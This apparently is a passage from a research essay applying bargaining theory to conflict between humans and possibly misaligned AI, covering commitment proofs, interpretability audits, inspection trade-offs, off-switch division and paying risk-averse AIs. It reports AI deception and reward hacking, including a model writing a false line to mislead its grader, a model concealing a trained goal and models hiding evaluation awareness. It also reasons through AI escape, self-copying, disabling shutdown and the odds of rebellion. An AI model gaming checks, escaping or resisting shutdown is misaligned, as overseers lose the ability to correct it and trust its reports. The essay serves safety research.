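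Earlier theorems about commitment devices covered only agreements in which no party would gain by lying about its private information. This excluded many efficient settlements, because a weak party would gain by claiming to be strong. The parties in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model prove what they reveal instead of just stating it, so the model can include these settlements.

The theorem guarantees that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the parties will choose it. War can also be an equilibrium. Parties that both want peace might still write instructions for different settlements, and each would then treat the other as a cheat. The proof also assumes that the parties start from the same prior, that nobody can fake the information they reveal, and that everyone can read and rely on everyone else's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI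 systems can do this yet. They offer the theorem as an ideal for designers to work towards.

If each party will cooperate only when the other does, neither can decide first. One early solution was a computer program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but a single different character in the code would stop two such programs from cooperating. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a design by Caspar Oesterheld that doesn't require matching code. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would respond to it and does the same. The opponent's program may be simulating it too, but sooner or later one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation, which ends the chain.

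In their version, the programs disclose private information in the same way. A player can still gain by cheating, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 1 per cent. The design also has to prevent a program from detecting whether it is making the real decision or running inside another program's simulation. Otherwise, the program could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in reality, much as an AI model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

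### Inspecting a copy

Clifton suggests that AIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe how this might work without revealing every secret. Each AI puts a copy of itself into a sealed computing environment. The copies read each other's code in full, but they can report to the originals only what both sides' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes all its contents. Both AIs need to trust the environment, but they don't need a mediator to make decisions for them.

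The obvious objection is that an AI could submit a harmless version of itself for inspection while the real one kept operating elsewhere. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that a party would have to show that the code it shared really governs its behaviour, but they do not solve this problem. An AI could let the other side examine the machine it is running on, but the inspection would reveal nothing about copies on other machines. If a trusted company hosted the AI and certified which version was running, the two sides would depend on a third party, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

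As long as an AI runs only on its developer's computers, humans are better placed to inspect it than a rival AI would be, because the developer already has the original and does not need to ask for a copy. This advantage disappears if the AI escapes or secretly copies itself.

But someone who has the true copy may still not understand it. The programs in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof can work out each other's commitments by running each other's code. A neural network's commitments, if it has any, are implicit in an enormous number of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that even two AIs could recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

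### What interpretability can show now

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings. When a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry information from one stage of its computation to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into English. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the original. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

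They tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to give whatever answers it predicted its scoring system would favour, and to conceal this goal. Its training data included an invented paper listing 52 biases of such scoring systems, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. An AI auditor using the translated activations could find the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

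This is direct evidence that researchers can sometimes uncover a goal that a model is hiding. But people had planted this goal, so they knew when the auditor had found it. The result also depended on where in the network they looked. Translations from a later stage mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. If nobody knew an AI's goals, an auditor who looked in the wrong part of the network might find some of its biases and miss the reason for them.

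The method can also catch some kinds of deception. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut, in a programming task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but the translated activations described it as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic says the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

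Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. To check for false alarms, they applied the method to 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged two, or 4 per cent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, however, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because it sampled only 50 points in each very long response.

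The translations contain many false statements. Some quote sentences that do not appear in the text the model was reading, and more training did not make this less common. Researchers can catch these mistakes by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check a statement about what the model believes or wants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust recurring broad themes more than specific details, and they use the scores to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In some early trials, the translations became garbled even as the reconstructed activations became more accurate, so an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true translation.

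Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The need for such research is growing because people can learn less from what models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

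Much of the Anthropic team's recent work investigates what led models to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. Humans bargaining with an AI would need to know what would lead it to do such things before it did them, and especially how far it would go to resist them. That depends on what it would do in situations it has never faced. Today's methods read what a model represents at a given moment, and it may represent nothing about a fight until one begins. Clifton suggests that, for very complex AIs, the only way to find out might be to run expensive simulations of them in many imagined conflicts.

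Even an unreliable check could change how the two sides behave. In the earlier invented example of sandbagging, humans halted every AI that showed its ability, because 30 per cent of such AIs were misaligned and the payoffs justified letting them continue only if at most 20 per cent were. Suppose a check catches 60 per cent of the misaligned AIs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the aligned ones. Only about 15 per cent of the AIs that passed would be misaligned, so humans would let them continue. An aligned AI would then have a 95 per cent chance of continuing if it showed its ability, compared with 80 per cent if it hid its ability and humans halted every AI they caught hiding.

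In this example, any method that caught more than about 45 per cent of misaligned AIs would be good enough. Nobody knows whether current methods reach that rate. To measure their error rates, researchers would need many AIs whose real goals they already knew, and so far they have only models in which they planted the goals themselves.

### How inspection weakens the inspected side

States face a similar problem when they try to limit weapons. Building weapons, like fighting, wastes resources that both sides could keep, yet agreements to stop are uncommon. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Inspections must be thorough enough to give the monitoring state a good chance of catching cheating. But inspectors also learn things that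 would help their own side in a war, and if they learn too much, their government will prefer to abandon the deal and exploit the information. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

If inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With unlimited access, inspectors would notice a violation at once, and their government could respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be worse off militarily, and both would save the money they would have spent on weapons.

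Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never provided enough reassurance, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor through ordinary spying, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, although the trade-off between transparency and security may not have caused all of them.

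The trade-off is worst when what inspectors need to see is in the same place as other secrets. An AI is an extreme case, because one set of parameters contains its goals, abilities and weaknesses. The tools for reading a model can also help people control it. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in its background instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They took a text translation of the model's activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted the edited text back into activations. When they used the difference this edit made to adjust the model's own activations, it became much more likely to give an odd number. An AI that helped humans read its goals might therefore also help them change those goals.

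An AI in its developer's data centre cannot turn inspectors away as Iraq could, so the trade-off does not prevent humans from inspecting it. But the trade-off does give the AI a reason to escape or resist before interpretability tools improve. If it expects humans to be able to read and edit its goals next year, its bargaining position is getting worse, and it has the same motive to fight early as any other declining power.

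Humans have secrets to protect as well. They could show an AI how they monitor it, to convince it that a rebellion would fail, but this would also help it avoid detection.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* about verifying an agreement between states not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all mental tasks. They argue that verification has tended to succeed when inspectors could easily distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and the weapon was not part of the wider economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, while AI systems that businesses already use would meet neither.

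### What an AI can learn about humans

Almost all of this research helps humans understand AI. An AI has no comparable way to find out what a company's board or a government intends. It can read their public statements and past decisions, but its developer controls much of what it sees. Even if it judged today's leaders accurately, a new chief executive or a newly elected government might not keep their promise.

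Conditional disclosure therefore fails because the AI would have to confirm that humans had bound themselves not to exploit what it revealed, and humans have no source code for it to inspect. Humans could put a simple promise into a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. An AI could read the program and confirm that it would, say, release a payment on a certain date. But humans would probably still control the computers that ran the program, and no program can stop a government from going back on a promise not to shut an AI down.

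Better interpretability could even give humans less reason to keep their promises to AIs. Suppose a developer offers an AI computing power in return for an honest account of how it could escape. If the developer could find the answer in the AI's activations, it would no longer need to provide the computing power. An AI can bargain with its secrets, so a fully transparent AI might have to accept a worse deal. Humans might welcome that, but an AI that expects to lose its secrets without getting anything in return has less to gain from cooperating while it still has them.

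An independent body might narrow the gap by auditing how developers treat their AIs and publishing the results. It would need more freedom than METR had in its review of Anthropic's report, because an AI would have little reason to trust findings that the developer could suppress.

### Stronger commitments and stronger threats

If parties could commit perfectly, they could make peace agreements that nobody would break. Clifton warns that partial progress towards perfect commitment could make conflict worse, because a party that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat.

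Suppose A can threaten to do damage worth 0.4 to B unless B hands over 0.3 of the disputed resources, and that A would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. If A cannot commit itself to following through, B knows that A would gain nothing by doing so, so B refuses and no damage is done. Suppose instead that A can commit itself, and that 70 per cent of opponents would give in while the rest would refuse on principle. A expects to gain 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.18, so it makes the threat. In the 30 per cent of cases where the opponent refuses, A has to carry out the threat, which destroys 0.5 in total. Without the ability to commit, A would have had no reason to make the threat. Clifton reports that unpublished models at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies such conflicts, support the general point that the ability to commit can lead to conflict.

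Proving a commitment also does not help two sides that have already bound themselves to incompatible demands. Clifton suggests commitments with a fallback, so that if demands clash, the two sides would move to a second round of bargaining instead of fighting. Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it would respond to a threat of something harmless, such as a simulation of clouds, as it would to a threat against something its designers valued. An opponent could then make the harmless threat instead, and little would be lost if it carried the threat out. Both proposals require the parties to prepare before a crisis, and opponents must also find the surrogate goal convincing enough to threaten it.

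### Successors and shifting power

Humans who had verified an AI's goals would still not know what its successor would want. Developers retrain and replace their models, and each new version needs a new inspection. An AI that meant to keep an agreement might also change as it learned, or build a more capable system that did not share its intentions. Clifton describes a remedy in which an AI builds a successor whose goal is to carry out the agreement. The other side would still have to check that the successor had this goal. Clifton also notes that AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design such a successor, and that an AI facing rivals might not want to take the time to build one.

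Verification is most useful when the two sides disagree about strength. They can often test abilities directly, and an AI that wants humans to take it seriously has reason to cooperate with the tests. Resolve is harder to verify because it concerns events that have not happened. Verification would also leave the AI's uncertainty about humans largely unchanged.

Monitoring helps with commitment problems only if someone can still act on what the inspectors find. If an AI agreed not to improve itself, reliable monitoring could make the agreement work, because humans would learn of a violation while they were still strong enough to respond. If the AI is going to become stronger regardless of the agreement, monitoring only shows humans how much power they are losing. In the two-period example, humans and the AI fought even though they knew everything about each other.

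## Whether control of AI and of the long-term future can be divided

The bargaining model treats every dispute like Fearon's $100, which two people can split in any proportion they like. Some of the things that humans and an AI might fight over seem impossible to split this way. Humans either can switch an AI off or they can't, and a civilisation that lasts for millions of years may decide only once which values it will follow. If the two sides cannot divide such things, there may be no settlement available to them.

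A stake is indivisible if the parties cannot split it, share it, take turns with it or compensate each other for it. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war in which each would lose a tenth of the stake's value to the fighting. War is then worth 0.4 of the stake to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. But if one side has to take everything, the other would rather fight than get nothing.

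Even a stake that can be divided may prevent a settlement if it can't be divided finely enough. Suppose A has a 0.55 chance of winning and each side would lose only 0.01 of the stake's value by fighting. Both sides will then accept a settlement only if A's share is between 0.54 and 0.56. If they can divide the stake only into tenths, no division works, because 0.5 is too little for A and 0.6 is too much for B. This could matter for the long-term future, because the bargaining range depends on how large the losses from war are relative to the stake. A war that devastated the Earth would destroy only a tiny fraction of what a civilisation could build across many stars, so a side that values that future in proportion to its size would see the losses from almost any war as small. The bargaining range is then narrow, and the parties need to be able to divide the stake finely.

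### Payments, linked disputes and lotteries

Fearon's remedies for an indivisible stake were making payments, linking disputes, taking turns and holding lotteries. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Linking two disputes lets a side that gives way in one gain in the other. Mafia bosses seem to have avoided wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families.

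In the example with only two outcomes, a payment would solve the problem. A could take the whole stake and give B something else worth 0.5, which leaves each side with 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war. But this works only if A has something outside the dispute that B values that much. Humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for its agreement on one matter. If the dispute is about control of everything, neither side has anything outside it to offer.

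Fearon accepted that leaders often fail to divide things that could be divided in principle, but he thought the obstacle was usually domestic politics rather than the thing itself. Nobody in 1870 proposed that the rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, with three years for one and one for the other, because people at home would not have tolerated such a break with convention. Seventeenth-century rulers traded land more easily than later leaders did, partly because nationalism had not yet made territory harder to give away.

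### Why a fair lottery may not keep the peace

Powell treated indivisibility as a commitment problem because both sides would prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, if they could trust the loser to accept the result. If the stake is worth 1 to each side, the AI would win a war with probability 0.3, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake's value, then fighting is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humans. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.3 to the AI and 0.7 to humans.

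Whoever loses the draw has a reason to fight anyway. An AI that loses gets nothing if it accepts the result but expects 0.24 from fighting, and humans who lose expect 0.56. Powell compared this to a contract dispute in which both parties want to avoid the expense of a trial. Arbitration helps them only if the loser can't take the case to court afterward. Powell therefore counted two rationalist explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, instead of Fearon's three.

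Clifton agrees, but separately lists the case in which the parties cannot randomise. That case should be rare, because even two sides that distrust each other can randomise by each sealing a secret number in an envelope and then adding the numbers together. If the AI wins when the total ends in 0, 1 or 2, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

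The loser of a lottery has less reason to fight if the parties divide the stake into many small parts and draw for each one. If they draw for 100 equal items at even odds, each side gets between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. This may be why the Mafia's lotteries worked, since a family that lost one contract could hope to win the next. The loser of a single draw for control of the future would have no later draw to win, so that lottery would need much stronger enforcement.

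### Stakes that people make indivisible

Powell assumes that people would accept a lottery, but research on holy places and national territory suggests that they often refuse any division. The political scientist Ron Hassner, whose work Powell discusses, argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that disputed land seems more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts.

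Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that how the parties justify their claims determines whether territory seems indivisible. Her cases include Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir. Negotiators choose justifications to gain an advantage, but these can have unintended effects. Some justifications build ties between the two sides and let each see the other's claim as legitimate. Others lock the parties into positions where they cannot recognise any rival claim.

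Powell replied that such attitudes may make states bargain harder, but that both sides would still prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds. This is true only if the parties care who gets the site and not how they settle the matter. Suppose a lottery gives a group an even chance of keeping a shrine, but its members think that gambling with the shrine is as bad as losing 0.3 of its value. The lottery is then worth only 0.2 to them, so they would prefer a war worth 0.4. Many people might feel the same about drawing lots for humanity's future. An AI might not, unless its training had given it rules that it would refuse to trade away.

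If Goddard is right, how each side argues its case early on could limit what it can accept later. A government that called human control of AI sacred might get better terms at first, but its voters might then reject any deal in which humans shared that control.

### The off-switch

The two sides could divide control of an off-switch, even though a switch that works only sometimes is a poor safeguard. They could bargain over who may use it, what evidence that person needs, and whether it pauses the AI or deletes it. For example, they might agree that humans can pause the AI for a week at any time, but can delete it only after an independent panel finds that it has broken a rule.

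The harder problem, which Goldstein illustrated with the Golan Heights, is that each of these terms affects who would win a fight. Fearon gives another example. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The obstacle was this distrust of Stalin rather than any difficulty in dividing the islands.

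An AI would be in Finland's position if humans asked it to accept an off-switch, as would humans if an AI asked them to give one up. Shutdown under agreed conditions is a sensible compromise, but if humans can physically press the switch at any time, the conditions are only a promise. They could make the promise firmer by requiring two keys and giving one to a body the AI trusts. That body could then block a shutdown in an emergency, or deliberate for so long that the AI finished whatever it was doing. The switch also fails if the AI can secretly disable it or has a copy running elsewhere.

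The two sides might avoid a shift in power by pairing one concession with another. Fearon describes a similar practice in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory often let its rivals make matching gains to give them less reason to attack. Humans could give up the right to delete an AI on their own authority if the AI gave up its access to outside networks. If the two concessions cancelled out, neither side would be weaker in the next negotiation. But the two sides would have to agree on how much each concession would matter in a war, and they have no good way to measure that.

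### Freedom to improve and to copy itself

Self-improvement and copying are easier to divide than an off-switch, because they come in amounts. An agreement could limit how much computing power an AI uses for training, or how many copies of itself it runs.

Even a limited right to improve would shift some power to the AI, as Goldstein warns, but a small shift need not lead to war. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which one side repeatedly demands territory from the other, and each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds. As long as that chance rises smoothly with territory, the two sides never fight.

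Suppose an AI demands computing power in this way. Each side starts with half of the total, and its chance of winning a war equals its share. Both sides value each round 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the current round counts for a tenth of the whole future. War would reduce humans' payoff by 0.2 on the same scale.

1. If humans fight now, they expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
2. If they give the AI another 0.02, they hold 0.48 in this round. They could then expect 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28 from fighting in the next.
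3. Giving in is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.3, so humans gain nothing by fighting over the demand.
4. The AI can make the same demand again in each round. After 15 rounds, humans hold 0.2, and a war would cost them as much as they could expect to win. The AI can then take the rest.

Humans could avoid war by making one small concession after another and still end up with nothing. Anyone who recommends small concessions to keep the peace has to explain why the concessions would stop.

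War becomes possible in this model if one small concession causes a jump in power. Powell calculated that, when both sides care enough about the future, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, where d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, for example, a single concession would have to raise the AI's chance of winning by at least 0.25.

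Letting an AI run 1,001 supervised copies instead of 1,000 would change very little, but letting it run even one on a machine that no human controls might change a great deal, because that copy could make others. A quota on supervised copies is therefore a more promising compromise than a right to any unsupervised ones. Self-improvement is harder to divide safely, since nobody knows in advance which round of training will produce a jump in dangerous abilities. A limit on computing power would also fail if the AI found ways to do much more with the same hardware.

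### The values of long-lasting institutions

Humans and an AI might disagree about what the institutions of the far future should protect. Some of these questions may have only a few possible answers. Fearon mentions abortion as a possible example from domestic politics, though he is not wholly convinced by it. But people with different values can often share power by living under separate laws or by voting. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, which would divide influence over decisions without giving each side its own territory.

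When two sides have different priorities, giving each control of what it values more can leave both better off than splitting everything equally. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about agreements between great powers and between individuals, calls this moral trade. Suppose humans place 90 per cent of the value on what happens on Earth and 10 per cent on what happens elsewhere, while an AI does the reverse. If they share control of both equally, each gets half of what it wants, but if humans govern Earth and the AI governs the rest, each gets 90 per cent.

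Forethought also considers deals that depend on the answer to a moral question. One person might care much more about having influence if there are objective moral facts, while another cares equally either way. The first could get more influence if there are such facts in exchange for less if there aren't. They would need a judge, and Forethought suggests an AI model that both trust. Humans and an AI could make a similar deal, but they would probably disagree about who should judge.

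Separate territories don't work when one side objects to a practice wherever it happens. If humans thought that an AI's projects would cause great suffering, moving those projects to another star system would not satisfy them. Some people may also see any compromise over values as a betrayal, much as they would see a compromise over a holy site. Of the four things considered here, shared values seem the most likely to become indivisible because of what people believe about them.

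### The physical resources of the future

Energy, land, computing hardware and other planets are much easier to divide. Forethought gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other has 1. With an agreement, each could have 5,000.

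Both countries in the example care about proportional gains, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of winning is worth no more to them than a guaranteed 100 units, far less than the 5,000 each would get from an equal split. Both sides prefer the equal split unless one has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

The same figures can describe humans and an AI. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the same preferences, it would want at least 6,310 units, so humans could get up to 3,690. An AI that valued every extra unit equally would want about 9,500, which would still leave humans up to 500 units, or 50 times what they had at the start.

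Enforcing such a division would be harder than agreeing on it. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow at the same rate and retaliate against small violations before either got far ahead. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation could be decisive. An AI that could copy itself might grow much faster than a human society unless it agreed to hold back. The parties would also have to treat near and distant resources differently. A share of today's computing power would immediately help its owner in a war, while a share of a distant galaxy would be only a promise for a very long time.

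### A settlement that happens only once

A permanent settlement of who controls the future would give the losing side no second chance. Losing parties accept election results partly because they expect another election, and a Mafia family can wait for the next contract. Turn-taking is a poor way to divide permanent control because the side that went first could use its turn to make sure the other never got one.

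But two sides can divide control by place or by subject without taking turns, and they need to do so only once. The more serious worry is that they might make a mistake they can't correct. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Humans who signed an early agreement with an AI might likewise give up resources whose value they did not yet understand.

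One remedy is to settle only part of the future at a time. Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover just the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But whichever side is stronger at the time of the review can demand better terms, and both sides may race to gain strength beforehand. If an AI's power keeps growing, humans should expect each review to go worse for them than the last.

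Humans therefore have reason to want some terms to be permanent and others to stay open. They could seek a minimum share that no later review could reduce, and leave most other questions for later. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit early on, perhaps to 10 per cent, and having a way to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. Someone would have to decide which deals to cancel, and that power could become a strategic prize, like the off-switch. The minimum share would also be worth little if nobody could enforce it against a much stronger AI.

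Waiting until everyone is wiser has a drawback, because by then one side may be sure of winning and have little reason to share. In the example with 10,000 units, an AI with an even chance of winning and a preference for proportional gains would concede up to 9,900 units to avoid a fight. At a 95 per cent chance it would concede up to 3,690, and at 99 per cent only about 880.

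## Attitudes to risk and preferences that favour fighting

In the example with 10,000 units, an AI that cared about proportional gains would concede far more to avoid a fight than one that valued every unit equally. The two AIs have the same chance of winning a war but different attitudes to risk.

A risk-averse party would rather have half of the stake for certain than an even chance of all or nothing, while a risk-neutral party values the two equally. A risk-seeking party prefers the gamble, and Fearon's result does not cover this case.

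### How risk attitudes change the range

Suppose humans and an AI are equally likely to win a war, and that war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, where winning everything is worth 1. Humans are risk-neutral, so they will let the AI have up to 0.6. The share that the AI will accept depends on how it values a share x:

| AI's attitude | Value of a share x | Smallest share it accepts | Bargaining range |
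|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | x | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.6 |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 0.63 | None |

War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to all three AIs, because each values the whole stake at 1 and none of it at 0. But a share of 0.16 is worth that much to the risk-averse AI, while the risk-seeking AI needs a share of 0.63, which is more than humans will concede. Humans and the risk-seeking AI would both prefer an even lottery to war if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

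Even a risk-seeking AI can settle if war is destructive enough. If war lowered each side's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same AI would accept 0.55 and humans would concede up to 0.7.

Risk aversion makes peace easier to reach, but the more risk-averse side tends to get worse terms. The standard prediction in bargaining theory is the Nash solution, which Mohseni also uses. It is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. For the risk-averse AI in the table, that product is (√x − 0.4)(0.6 − x), which is largest when the AI's share, x, is 0.36. A risk-neutral AI would get 0.5. The risk-averse AI settles for less because it has more to fear if the talks fail. If humans were the risk-averse side and the AI were risk-neutral, humans would get 0.36 and the AI 0.64.

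### What an AI's goals imply about risk

An AI can be risk-averse without feeling fear. If it maximises the expected achievement of some goal, its attitude to gambles over resources depends on how much each additional unit of resources helps with that goal.

Some goals have diminishing returns, and some of these are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources achieves them almost completely. An AI with such a goal gains little from winning everything and may lose a lot by fighting. An AI with an insatiable goal is risk-neutral if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. If an AI has a threshold goal, resources are worth nothing to it until it has enough to achieve that goal. An AI that needs nine-tenths of the stake gets no value from a share of 0.6, so it would fight in the example above. If it needs only a hundredth, humans can satisfy it easily.

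Carl Shulman argued that most goals would make an AI cautious about conflict. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) considers AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. When such an AI is less likely to win, it is less able to do harm and has less reason to try. Its choice depends on how much it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Shulman suggested building AIs with demands that humans could satisfy using few resources, and making commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it gets from winning. In a later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, he argued that very different goals would make AIs risk-averse about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions.

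Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based mostly on Shulman's work, gave the example of an AI with an 80 per cent chance of escaping and taking over the universe. If it fails, humans shut it down. If shutdown is worth 0 to the AI and the universe is worth 1, it should cooperate only for a guaranteed reward worth more than 0.8. Such a reward may be very small if the AI has a satiable goal, although it sounds enormous.

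Salamon illustrated this with an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of the whole universe. If it needs the whole universe to reach the maximum, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far more than the universe could hold, the AI may care mostly about the tiny chance that some undiscovered physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want enough resources to run experiments, and Salamon suggested that this might make it fairly risk-averse too, because twice as much of the universe would not make a discovery twice as likely.

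This argument shows that an AI could want vast resources without being inclined to gamble for them, but not that most AIs would be risk-averse, since we don't know what goals training will produce. Mohseni instead assumes that an AI's goals are insatiable when arguing that a very capable AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned for humans to stay as well off as they were before AI.

### Giving an AI something to lose

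Risk aversion does not prevent a rebellion if the AI gets nothing from peace. Suppose an AI expects its developer to delete it next month, and it has a 5 per cent chance of escaping. If failure also means deletion, it loses nothing by trying, so even a very risk-averse AI should try. Its attitude to risk matters once humans make it an offer. If humans are certain to keep their word, a risk-neutral AI needs an offer of at least 5 per cent of what it could win. A risk-averse AI that values a share x at √x needs only 0.25 per cent, while a risk-seeking AI that values it at x² needs more than 22 per cent.

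*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them to cooperate. Without such training, a misaligned AI with an even chance of taking the whole universe might cooperate only if humans offered it more than half, and it might not believe so large an offer.

They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that an AI makes the same choice about a gamble however rich it is. In their main example, the AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), so $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.99, and no fortune is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI has an even chance of taking over the universe, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay what they promised.

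1. Rebellion gives it a 50 per cent chance of something worth almost 1, so it expects 0.5.
2. A promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. This is more than 0.5 when x is above about $393.

A promise of $394 is therefore enough. If humans paid it as a wage and the AI discounted future payments by 10 per cent a year, the wage would be about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90 per cent sure of being paid, a total of $82 would be enough.

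Developers would not have to get an AI's risk aversion exactly right. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would be almost risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, but humans could still buy its cooperation for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. But an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

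No payment works if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. An AI that thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, and that humans had a 90 per cent chance of keeping their word, would reject any sum, because even unlimited wealth would give it a utility of no more than 1. Thornley and MacAskill expect less powerful AIs to be easier to persuade with payment, partly because what looks like a chance to take over might be a test.

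A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so humans would lose the warning that earlier, failed rebellions might give. The reply was that humans could pay an AI to reveal convincing evidence of its own misalignment, which would warn them without the damage of a rebellion. This works only if the AI accepts the deal, and an AI that expected to become much stronger soon might prefer to wait.

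Preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe also seems absurd, so a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of the preference. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preference is strange but consistent, and nobody could exploit it by offering the AI a series of trades that left it worse off. Repeating the gamble would not weaken the preference either. Some risk-averse agents would reject a gamble once but accept a hundred of them, because the wins and losses tend to even out, but a CARA agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

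Risk aversion can be dangerous if it applies to the wrong thing. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and is very averse to the worst outcomes. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. It might also try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

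### How AI models treat gambles now

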